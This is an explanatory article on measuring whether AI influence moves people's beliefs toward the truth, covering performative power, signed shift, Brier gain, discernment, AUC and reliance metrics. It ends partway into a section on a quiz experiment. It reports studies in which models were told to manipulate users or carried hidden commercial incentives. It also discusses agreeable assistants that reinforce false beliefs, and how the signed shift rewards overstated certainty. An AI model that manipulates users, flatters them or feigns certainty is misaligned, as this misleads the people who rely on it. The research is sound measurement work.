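# Scoring AI influence by whether it moves people's beliefs toward the truth

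## What does it mean to judge AI influence by accuracy?

Accuracy-conditioned scores measure influence, counting a change of belief as good if it moves toward the true answer and bad if it moves away. They apply to any source of influence, but AI systems, chiefly chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce language), have prompted the recent interest in them. Studies of AI persuasion more commonly use raw steering measures, which record how far a system moves people in some direction, regardless of the truth.

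The two kinds come apart because a good teacher and a skilled liar can move a listener equally far. On a raw steering measure they get the same result. What separates them is where the listener ends up, and to score that, somebody has to say what the true answer is. (Whether the influence respected the listener's autonomy is a separate question.)

### Two statements and three assistants

Suppose a person has no firm view on two statements: "sound travels faster in water than in air", which is true, and "bats are blind", which is false. A researcher asks her how likely she thinks each one is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her answer is called her credence, and in this example it is 0.40 for both statements. She then talks with an AI assistant, and the researcher asks again. The change in her credence is the belief shift. The table gives her credences after talking with each of three imaginary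 assistants: one that teaches, one that lies, and one that agrees with any statement put to it.

| Assistant | Credence in the true statement | Credence in the false statement | Average distance moved | Average movement toward the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Liar | 0.40 to 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Agreeable assistant | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

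The fourth column is a raw steering measure, and it is the same for all three. To fill in the last column, the researcher needs a truth label for each statement to score the shift against. The label has to come from a certifier, which can be a person, body, procedure or later event. Here a table of physical constants and a zoologist would do, and hardly anyone would dispute either. The last column also uses the simplest formula available, and other formulas weigh the same shifts differently.

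### Performative power

The most general raw steering measure comes from work on competition law. Regulators find it hard to define the market in which a video platform or a search engine competes. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed instead measuring how much the people on a platform change when the platform changes its algorithm. The name refers to predictions that alter what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a service whose published forecasts of road traffic can change the traffic. The service's performative power is how much it can change the traffic by changing its forecasts.

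The formal definition starts from a population *U* of participants and a set *F* of actions open to the firm, such as deploying a different recommendation algorithm. For each participant *u*, *z(u)* is some piece of data about her as things stand, for instance the time she spends watching a certain genre of video. The same piece of data, had the firm taken action *f*, is *z_f(u)*. Performative power is then

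$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

The effect of an action is the average distance between people's data with the action and without it. The firm's power is the largest such effect among all its possible actions (strictly, the least upper bound). An investigator who can estimate the effect of just one action therefore has a lower bound on the firm's power, without needing to know its prices, competitors or aims.

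This measure can also be applied to beliefs. Let *z(u)* be a person's credence in a statement, and let the distance be the absolute difference between two credences. If the credences in the example would have stayed at 0.40 without a conversation, then a developer able to deploy any one of the three assistants has a performative power of at least 0.30. Because a distance is never negative and is the same in both directions, the formula measures only the size of a change, not its direction or whether it brought people closer to the truth. A system that raised credences by 0.30 in half the population and lowered them by 0.30 in the other half would also score 0.30, even though the average credence had not changed.

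In the theory, accuracy refers to the firm's predictions. Hardt and colleagues say a firm can improve these by learning, which means fitting its model to people as they are, or by steering, which means changing people so that they are easier to predict. For example, a video platform that rewards creators for consistency makes its audience's behaviour easier to forecast. The paper shows that performative power sets an upper bound on what a firm can gain by steering. Steering can make the platform's forecasts more accurate even if no viewer's beliefs become more accurate.

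### Belief flips and belief strengthening

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, measures influence in a setting closer to actual conversations with AI. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave a position from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to split money between two investment funds, or on which of two food supplements to prefer. About two thirds then talked with the model for at least five turns while it argued for a side the researchers had assigned. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt ("explicit steering"). In the other, they gave it the same sort of covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive ("non-explicit steering"). The rest of the participants read one-sided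 arguments on flip cards, with no AI involved. Everyone then gave their position again.

The scoring depends on where a participant started. Someone who started on the opposite side from the assigned goal counts as a belief flip if they crossed the midpoint of 50. Someone who started on the same side as the goal, or at exactly 50, counts as belief strengthening if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the goal's end of the scale. For example, a person who opposed a policy with a score of 40 and finished at 15 counts as strengthened.

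The paper reports these counts as odds ratios against the flip cards. In the finance study, 327 participants under explicit steering flipped and 175 did not, for odds of about 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, for odds of about 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome and condition | Public policy | Finance | Health |
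|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flip, explicit steering | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Belief flip, non-explicit steering | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Belief strengthening, explicit steering | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| Belief strengthening, non-explicit steering | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |

These careful measurements of steering have a direction, which performative power lacks, but the assigned goal sets that direction. Some participants met a model that favoured the stable fund and others one that favoured the risky fund, and a flip toward the model's favoured fund counted as a success. Even with real funds, at most one of these flips could have been toward the better investment. Here neither fund was better, because the researchers had invented both. They had also invented the supplements, and the policies were matters on which reasonable people differ. The researchers had good reason to use invented options,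 because they wanted to observe influence without doing participants real harm. They also note that their outcome measure may pick up ordinary persuasion along with manipulation.

The policy study supports that caution, because the model behaved very differently under two conditions and got much the same score. Under explicit steering, 30.3% of its responses contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people flipped or strengthened their view on policy.

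A study can leave truth out of its measures even when its topics are neither invented nor contested and its questions have right answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) had 304 participants rate factual claims, such as one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, on a slider from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Its two main measures record whether people switched to the AI's stance and how far their conviction moved toward or away from it. These measures suit a study of how tone and detail affect influence, but they don't distinguish people misled by a wrong answer from people corrected by a right one.

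### Good motives and true beliefs

Another way to separate good influence from bad is by motive. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) takes this approach with PUPPET, which includes a classification of manipulative dialogue and a dataset of 1,035 conversations. Participants asked GPT-4o everyday questions, for instance about loneliness or investing, and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the manipulative conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as selling the user paid products or making them dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as pointing them to cheaper options or to other people.

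We can't reliably judge whether a belief is true by whether the incentive to promote it is moral. For example, one statement in PUPPET is that paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices. A model with a commercial incentive has reason to push people toward that belief. This may well be objectionable, but whether it makes their beliefs more accurate depends on how well the tools work. If the paid tools are better, the commercially motivated model would make people's beliefs more accurate, while a well-meaning model that talked them out of paying would make their beliefs less accurate.

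The study's main outcome is again a distance, the absolute size of the belief shift. When direction is included, the average shift was only 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a median near zero, so people moved in both directions and much of the movement cancelled out. Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each conversation for truthfulness from 1 to 5. The correlation between that rating and the size of the shift was 0.004. An automated rating is weak evidence about truthfulness, but by this measure, the size of a person's shift did not predict how truthful the conversation had been.

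Raw measures of influence, which track how much beliefs move regardless of whether they move toward the truth, still have one advantage: nobody has to decide what is true. A developer can test before release whether a model could move millions of people on a disputed policy without first settling the dispute. A large capacity to steer beliefs is also a reason for concern, even while the model uses it to teach.

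### Goldman's veritistic value

The idea of judging influence by whether the resulting beliefs are true is older than chatbots. The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed it in his book *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), under the name "veritistic value". He wrote about social practices in general, such as testimony, newspapers, courts and rules about speech. An abstract titled *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) includes communication technologies among the things to assess.

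Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, calls a practice intellectually good if on average it increases its users' possession of truth. In his example, a rise in someone's degree of belief in a proposition from 0.40 to 0.80 is a gain if the proposition is true and a loss if it is false. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, sets out the formal version, in which the veritistic value of a belief state is the strength of the person's belief in the true answer. If a person has a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow and it does rain, their belief state has a value of 0.8 on that question. A practice earns credit when it raises this value and loses credit when it lowers it.

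For a group, Goldman averages the members' credences. Suppose four people begin with credences of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in a true proposition and end with 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80. The mean rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice produces a gain of 0.20, even though the third person ends up further from the truth. A full evaluation then averages the results over many uses of the practice.

That second average matters because honest evidence sometimes misleads. Goldman cites a proof, developed with Moshe Shaked, that a person who updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) will, on average, gain in truth-possession, provided that she judges correctly how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, and someone starts at 0.50. Her credence in the truth rises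 to 0.80 in four cases out of five and falls to 0.20 in the fifth, for an average of 0.68. An adviser who reported every result faithfully would still move one listener in five the wrong way, so a single conversation is weak evidence of an adviser's veritistic value.

Goldman rejected agreement as an alternative goal because a consensus that the earth is flat would be no intellectual achievement. His framework therefore assumes that a statement is true or false whether or not anyone believes it. He thinks this holds even for categories that people invented, such as the days of the week. It is still true or false that a speaker gave his talk on a Tuesday. He claims only that true belief has intellectual value, which other values can sometimes outweigh.

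An assessor may not know the truth either. Goldman replied that a clear definition is worth having even when it is hard to apply, much as a firm should specify what it wants in a job applicant before it looks for one. Olsson objected that writing the specification is a waste of time if nobody can ever tell whether an applicant meets it. His own solution is that many practices work equally well whatever the truth is. Asking a competent meteorologist about tomorrow's weather is a good idea whether or not it will rain, and an assessor can know that today. But a meteorologist who always says "rain" is right only when it rains, so an assessor has to work out her value in both cases and weight each by its probability.

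The agreeable assistant in the table corresponds to the second meteorologist. It would score +0.30 on true statements, the same as the teacher, so its fault would show only if we also tested it on false ones. Olsson's answer also assumes we already know the adviser is competent. With a new AI system, that is usually what we are trying to find out, and doing so requires a set of statements that someone has already established as true or false.

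### What a score needs

An accuracy-conditioned score needs three things. The first is a belief measured twice. A score based on belief flips leaves out how far the belief moved. It counts a participant who goes from 49 to 51 but not one who goes from 5 to 49, though the second moved 22 times as far. A score that uses the credences themselves includes that distance.

Judging AI influence by accuracy also requires a comparison group, because people revise their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI, and other sources of information would have moved them too. An AI system that moves people toward the truth should be credited only with what it adds to what they would otherwise have read. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, the model under explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible participants in health and 49% in finance, which on its own would suggest more influence in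 health. But the flip cards did the same for 58% of readers in health and only 17% in finance, so the model's advantage over the cards was larger in finance (odds ratio 4.76) than in health (1.04).

Raw steering measures can have both of these. Judging influence by accuracy adds the truth label, which determines the sign of the result. If the certifier had swapped the labels on the two statements about sound and bats, the teacher would score −0.30 and the liar +0.30 for the same answers.

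## How is a change of belief turned into a score?

The simplest accuracy-conditioned score is the signed shift, which is the movement toward the truth in the example of the three assistants. Let *p₀* be a person's credence in a statement before she talks with an AI system and *p₁* her credence afterwards. Let *t* be the truth label, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Then

$$\text{signed shift} = (2t-1)(p_1-p_0)$$

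The factor 2*t* − 1 equals +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, so it only sets the sign of the score. A person who goes from 0.60 to 0.80 on a true statement scores +0.20.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Participants started with an average belief of about 55 out of 100, and arguments in favour raised it by 13.6 points. A person whose belief in a false statement rises by about that much, from 0.55 to 0.69, scores −0.14.

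The signed shift equals Goldman's gain in veritistic value, because a person who lowers her credence in a false statement raises her credence in the true answer by the same amount. It can differ from a raw steering measure even when both use the same answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants assigned probabilities to possible answers before and after consulting a language model. Their credence in the model's preferred answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, a raw shift of 0.28, and their credence in the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75, a signed shift of 0.23. The signed shift is smaller because the model alone was right only 75% of the time, so some of the movement was toward wrong answers.

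Researchers also use the Brier gain, discernment and conditional switching, and these scores can rank the same two AI systems differently.

### Brier gain

The Brier gain measures how much closer a person's credence came to the truth in squared distance:

$$\text{Brier gain} = (p_0-t)^2-(p_1-t)^2$$

The name comes from the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy. For the true statement above, the squared distance falls from (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 to (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04, a gain of +0.12. For the false one, it rises from 0.55² = 0.30 to 0.69² = 0.48, a gain of about −0.17.

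The Brier gain equals the signed shift multiplied by the sum of the person's distances from the truth before and after. In the first example, the distances are 0.40 and 0.20, so the gain is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. A shift of a given size therefore changes the Brier score more when the person is further from the truth. On a true statement, moving from 0.10 to 0.30 gives a Brier gain of 0.32, while moving from 0.80 to 1.00 gives only 0.04, even though the signed shift is +0.20 in both cases.

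The Brier gain requires more detailed data, because researchers have to calculate it for each person and then average the results. Averaging the credences first gives a different answer. Suppose two people have credences of 0.10 and 1.00 in a false statement. Their average credence is 0.55, which squared is 0.30, but the average of their squared credences is about 0.51. The figure of −0.17 therefore applies to a person who goes from 0.55 to 0.69, and researchers can't calculate a whole group's gain from its average ratings.

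The answers also have to be probabilities, so a person who answers 70 out of 100 must mean that the statement is 70% likely to be true. Many surveys instead ask how accurate or reliable a headline seems on a four- or seven-point scale. A signed shift still makes sense on such a scale, because the researcher only needs to know which end is right, but a squared distance from the truth has no clear meaning.

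### Why the signed shift rewards overconfidence

The extra demands are worth meeting when the evidence on a question is incomplete. Suppose 100 statements each have a 0.7 chance of being true, and users initially give each one a probability of 0.50. An assistant that conveyed the evidence faithfully would move users to 0.70, while one that presented every statement as certain would move them to 1.00.

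About 70 of the statements will turn out true and 30 false. The assistant that claims certainty moves its users 0.50 in the right direction 70 times and 0.50 in the wrong direction 30 times, for an average signed shift of +0.20. The faithful assistant moves them only 0.20 each time, for an average of +0.08. The assistant that overstates its case therefore scores higher on signed shift, but it scores lower on Brier gain.

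| Users move from 0.50 to | Expected signed shift | Expected Brier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| 0.90 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

By the Brier gain, users who end up at a credence of 0.90 are no better informed than when they started, and users who end up certain are worse informed. This is because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. At a credence of 1.00, each of the 30 false statements has a gain of −0.75, while each of the 70 true ones has a gain of only 0.25.

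The same holds for any probability. If a statement has a chance *q* of being true, the expected scores are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{signed shift}] = (2q-1)(p_1-p_0)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Brier gain}] = (p_0-q)^2-(p_1-q)^2$$

When *q* is above one half, the expected signed shift keeps rising as *p₁* rises, so the best strategy is to push the user's credence to 1. The expected Brier gain is highest when *p₁* equals *q*, the credence the evidence supports.

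This matters little for statements with conclusive evidence, such as the one about sound in water, because the right credence is close to 1. For those statements, the signed shift is a readable summary. But it would be a bad target for training an AI system and a bad way to compare systems on questions where the evidence is inconclusive. The problem isn't limited to questions about the future. If an assistant is right about 70% of the time on some class of medical questions and can't tell which of its answers are right, its best strategy under the signed shift is to sound certain about all of them.

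### True and false statements together

Even a well-chosen formula can mislead if the researcher tests only one kind of statement. Suppose talking with an AI system makes people doubt everything. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average belief in a set of false statements falls from 40 to 30. A researcher who tested only false statements would report a success. But if their average belief in a matching set of true statements also falls, from 60 to 50, they have become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false.

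Discernment captures this. It is the average belief in true statements minus the average belief in false ones:

$$\text{discernment} = \overline{p}_{\text{true}}-\overline{p}_{\text{false}}$$

In the example, it is 60 − 40 = 20 before the conversation and 50 − 30 = 20 after it.

*How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) argues for testing people on both true and false content. It discusses interventions such as warnings and training, but its reasons also apply to chatbots. A study that uses only false content ignores whether people believe what is true, yet a person who disbelieves accurate reports about vaccines may be as badly misled as one who believes in a false cure. People also see far more true news than false news, so an intervention that lowers belief in both equally could do more harm than good. Finally, a person may give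 false headlines a low rating either because they can spot falsehoods or because they distrust news in general, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

They recommend using discernment as the main outcome, then examining the true and false items separately. The second step is necessary because opposite changes in belief can raise discernment by the same amount. If belief in true statements rises by 15 points and belief in false ones rises by 5, discernment goes up by 10. It also goes up by 10 if belief in true statements falls by 5 and belief in false ones falls by 15.

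For a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, the average signed shift is half the change in discernment. In the example of general doubt, the average signed shift is zero because people moved 10 points the wrong way on the true statements and 10 points the right way on the false ones. The average Brier gain is slightly negative, at −0.01. These people already believed the true statements too little, and moving further from the truth on those statements increased the squared distance more than moving closer on the false ones reduced it.

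Ratings of true items also matter in practice. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined data from 67 experimental papers, covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. They converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news, for a discernment of 0.24. Participants' errors were slightly larger on true news, where they fell 0.40 short of full belief, than on false news, where they fell 0.36 short of full disbelief. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to improve people's acceptance of true news than their rejection of false news. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* similarly argues that it is a bigger problem when people reject true information that conflicts with their views than when they accept false information that fits them. An AI system could do a lot of good by helping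 people accept true information, and a study that used only false statements would not measure that benefit.

### Do the ratings reflect beliefs?

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object to measuring discernment by subtracting one average rating from another, because a rating depends both on how true a statement seems to someone and on how that person uses the scale. Higham gives an example from his own marking. He began his career in Canada, where undergraduate essays averaged about 70%. In Britain, 70% is a first-class mark, so he had to mark his first batch there again, aiming for an average of about 62%, even though he hadn't changed his mind about any of the essays.

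Such changes don't cancel out when we subtract one average from another. Higham and colleagues use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make judgements from uncertain evidence. In their model, each headline gives the reader some impression of truthfulness. True headlines give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from true and false headlines overlap. The reader then uses six thresholds to sort these impressions into ratings from 1 to 7. Higham and colleagues moved only the thresholds and kept the overlap fixed, so the imaginary readers were always equally good at telling true headlines from false ones.

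| How the reader uses the scale | Average rating, true | Average rating, false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole scale | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Demands more evidence for high ratings | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Gives mostly 1s and 7s | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

By the usual formula, the reader who favours extreme ratings has more than twice the discernment of the reader who uses the whole scale.

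Their alternative is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, a researcher takes each rating in turn as a cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, for example, the hit rate is the share of true items that people rated 5 or higher, and the false alarm rate is the share of false items that they rated 5 or higher. Each cut-off gives one point on a graph, with false alarms along the bottom and hits up the side. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, and the points run from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the area under the straight lines that join them is

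$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}(H_{k+1}+H_k)(F_{k+1}-F_k)$$

AUC is the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen true item a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the person does no better than chance, and 1 means they rate every true item above every false one.

The thresholds affect the AUC much less, as a small example shows. Suppose someone rates two true headlines 5 and 6 and two false ones 3 and 5. The difference in averages is 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. Later she rates the same true headlines 6 and 7 and the false ones 1 and 6, and the difference doubles to 3. But there are four ways to pair a true headline with a false one, and both times she rates the true headline higher in three pairs and the same in one, so the AUC stays at 0.875. In Higham and colleagues' three cases, the AUC varied by only 0.019.

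The AUC uses only the order of the ratings, so it discards information when they are genuine credences. Suppose a person starts with a credence of 0.51 in every true statement and 0.49 in every false one, and a good teacher brings her to 0.99 and 0.01. Her AUC stays at 1, the maximum, while her average signed shift is +0.48 and her average Brier gain is +0.24. It would be odd to say she learned nothing. The AUC also requires each person to rate several true and several false statements, whereas in many experiments on AI persuasion a participant discusses just one. The AUC is the better choice for vague rating scales, but when people give probabilities, it works best alongside the Brier gain.

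### The argument over inoculation games

The choice between these measures has changed the conclusions of research. Inoculation games try to protect people from misinformation by exposing them to a weakened dose of it. In *Bad News*, for example, the player acts as a fake news creator and gains followers through tricks such as impersonation and emotional language. Several experiments had people rate true and fake news items before and after playing, and reported that the game lowered belief in fake news more than belief in true news.

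Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers on *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*. They calculated the AUC and a separate index of response bias, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher the more readily people call items false. In one experiment with 96 players, the AUC went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be due to chance, while the bias index rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In another, the AUC stayed at 0.88 and the bias index rose from −0.16 to 0.14. They concluded that, when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more sceptical of all news and no better at telling true from false.

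Some results didn't fit this pattern. The AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 in the largest dataset, which covered 13,564 players but had no control group. In a smaller experiment with *Go Viral!*, it rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players. It also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 among people who hadn't played that game, so most of the apparent improvement in that experiment had nothing to do with the game.

The dispute has continued. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applied signal detection theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530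 participants and reached the opposite conclusion about inoculation, though it found better discrimination when researchers paid people for accuracy.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford notes that Simchon and colleagues drew on experiments from one extended research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as fake news that is unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them won't remove it. He also points to independent work by Hoes and colleagues (2024), who collected new data and found that people became more sceptical without getting better at telling true news from false. Whether inoculation works is still unsettled, but both sides now accept that a fall in belief in false news isn't enough to show that it does.

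Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that people can score as more sceptical on the bias index either because they demand more evidence before they answer "true" or because everything has come to seem less true to them. An AI system that had the second effect would have changed people's beliefs, not just their use of the scale, and made them less accurate about true items. The AUC alone would not show this harm, which is another reason to look at true and false items separately.

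### Switching to right and wrong advice

Another line of research starts from decisions. For example, a doctor looks at a scan and makes a diagnosis, an AI system offers its own, and the doctor decides whether to change her mind. People can go wrong by accepting bad advice or ignoring good advice, and researchers call avoiding both "appropriate reliance".

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring it by conditional switching. Participants first decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. The first decision is necessary because without it we can't tell whether the AI misled someone or merely agreed with a mistake that she would have made anyway. Two shares then summarise the results:

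$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{initially wrong people who adopted correct advice}}{\text{all initially wrong people who got correct advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{initially right people who resisted wrong advice}}{\text{all initially right people who got wrong advice}}$$

The abbreviations stand for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) presents them alongside two simpler measures. The switch fraction is the share of people who changed their answer to match the AI's after first disagreeing with it, regardless of who was right. Accuracy after initial disagreement counts only how many people ended up with the right answer.

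Suppose two groups of 60 people initially disagree with an AI system. In each group, 40 people are wrong and get correct advice, and 20 are right and get wrong advice.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Initially wrong, adopted correct advice | 30 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Initially right, resisted wrong advice | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| RAIR | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Switch fraction | 0.70 | 0.50 |
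| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The groups end up equally accurate, with 38 right answers each, but they responded to the advice differently. People in group A switched 75% of the time when the advice was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, so the quality of the advice made little difference to whether they switched. People in group B switched 60% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. If the AI system gave wrong advice more often, group A's accuracy would fall more than group B's.

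A single overall figure can hide this in real experiments too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people use AI advice. They raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But they had much the same effect on how often people followed the advice whether it was right or wrong. The paper warns against taking this improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often raises the overall score.

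The two shares can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples were more likely to adopt correct advice than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but less likely to resist wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. The examples could therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on which result was reported. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. It calculates separately how much people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom and how much they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad.

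Researchers haven't agreed on a standard. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR. Definitions differ too. If a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong, an older approach counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave it out because, they argue, when the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell which of them the person relied on.

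That exclusion makes sense for decisions but leaves a large gap for beliefs. Suppose a user has a credence of 0.70 in a false statement, and an agreeable assistant tells her she is right, which raises her credence to 0.90. Conditional switching does not count this change because she never switched sides, but her signed shift is −0.20 and her Brier gain is −0.32. This may be one of the most important kinds of harm from chatbots that tend to agree with their users, and only a score based on credences can detect it.

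### Subtracting the change in a control group

The comparison group that every such score needs enters the formula as a subtraction. Researchers assign people at random to use the AI system or to join a control group, and then calculate

$$\text{net score} = \overline{S}_{\text{AI}}-\overline{S}_{\text{control}}$$

Here *S* can be a signed shift, a Brier gain or any of the other measures.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, show the calculation at work. Their 1,265 participants rated political statements on a five-point scale, saw three responses to the same statement, and then rated it again. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a chatbot that the researchers had told which statements were true. Ratings moved toward the truth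 by an average of 0.35 points in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group. The chatbot therefore deserves credit for about 0.25 points, or 6% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. (The paper writes movement toward the truth as a negative number, and one of its tables swaps the two groups.)

Researchers can also use subtraction to score discernment, even if they measured beliefs only once. Suppose people who used an AI system rate true statements 70 on average and false ones 35, while the control group rates them 60 and 40. The effect on discernment is (70 − 35) − (60 − 40) = 15 points. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so the control group's ratings can replace the missing first measurement, but the researchers cannot tell how much any one person's beliefs changed.

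The meaning of the net score depends on what the control group does. If the control group does nothing, the score measures the effect of the whole experience. If it talks with the same chatbot about something unrelated, the score measures the effect of the relevant content. If it reads an ordinary article, the score shows whether the AI system is any better than the article. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's response replaced a third participant's, so the result compares the effect of a well-informed chatbot with that of one more ordinary opinion.

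*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) compared changes in people's most strongly held financial misconception with changes in their most strongly held neutral statement, one with no objectively correct answer. This was because any structured conversation might weaken a strongly held belief, whether or not it was mistaken. A shift on a neutral statement can't be scored as toward or away from the truth, so the comparison has to use the size of the change. The misconceptions moved more, which suggests that the conversations did more than make people less sure of themselves.

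### Balancing statements and averaging results

A researcher also has to choose how many true and false statements to include, and an unequal mix can give a nonzero score to a chatbot that shifts belief in true and false statements alike. Proma and colleagues used two false statements and one true one on each of their four topics. On such a set, a chatbot that lowered every credence by 0.10 would move people toward the truth twice and away from it once, for an average signed shift of +0.03. With one false statement for every two true ones, the same chatbot would score −0.03. The unequal mix doesn't explain Proma and colleagues' own result, which held for true and false statements separately.

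The easy solution is to average the true and false statements separately, then take the mean of the two averages. That gives the chatbot in the example a score of zero under either mix. Guay and colleagues point out that equal weights are a value judgement, since they treat believing one true item as being as good as believing one false item is bad. Someone who cares about people's everyday reading could reasonably give true items more weight because they are much more common. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to choose and publish the weights before running the experiment, so that nobody can pick the ones that give the best result.

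Even with equal numbers of true and false statements, the comparison can be unfair if people start much closer to the truth on one kind than on the other. Someone with a credence of 0.90 in a true statement can move at most 0.10 toward the truth, while someone with a credence of 0.60 in a false one can move 0.60. A set of familiar truths and popular myths would therefore make an AI system look good at correcting errors and poor at teaching facts, even if it were equally good at both.

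The last choice is what to average over. Suppose 900 people ask a chatbot about a popular statement and 100 ask about an obscure one. The average signed shift is +0.10 on the popular statement and −0.20 on the obscure one. The chatbot scores +0.07 if we average over users and −0.05 if we average over the two statements. The average over users measures the chatbot's effect on the people who used it, if the study's mix of questions matches real use. The average over statements is a better guide to how the chatbot would do on a topic that few people have asked about yet.

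The same distinction affects how certain the result is. Guay and colleagues recommend calculating a margin of error that accounts for how answers tend to be similar when they come from the same person or are about the same headline. Recruiting more people helps only with the similarity within each person's answers. If 1,000 people judge the same 12 statements, the researcher can estimate the effect on those statements precisely, but a prediction about any other statement still rests on a sample of 12.

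## Do AI systems move people toward the truth?

In experiments using questions with known answers, AI systems have made people more accurate by arguing for the right answer and less accurate by arguing for the wrong one. Whether people end up better informed therefore depends on how often the system is right and how well people can tell when it is wrong.

### A quiz with honest and dishonest persuaders

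*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2025 experiment in which 888 people in the United States took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with another participant, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the chat partner would argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

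The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee, so both groups had a reason to try. Without such a bonus, a model can look more persuasive than people only because the people made little effort.

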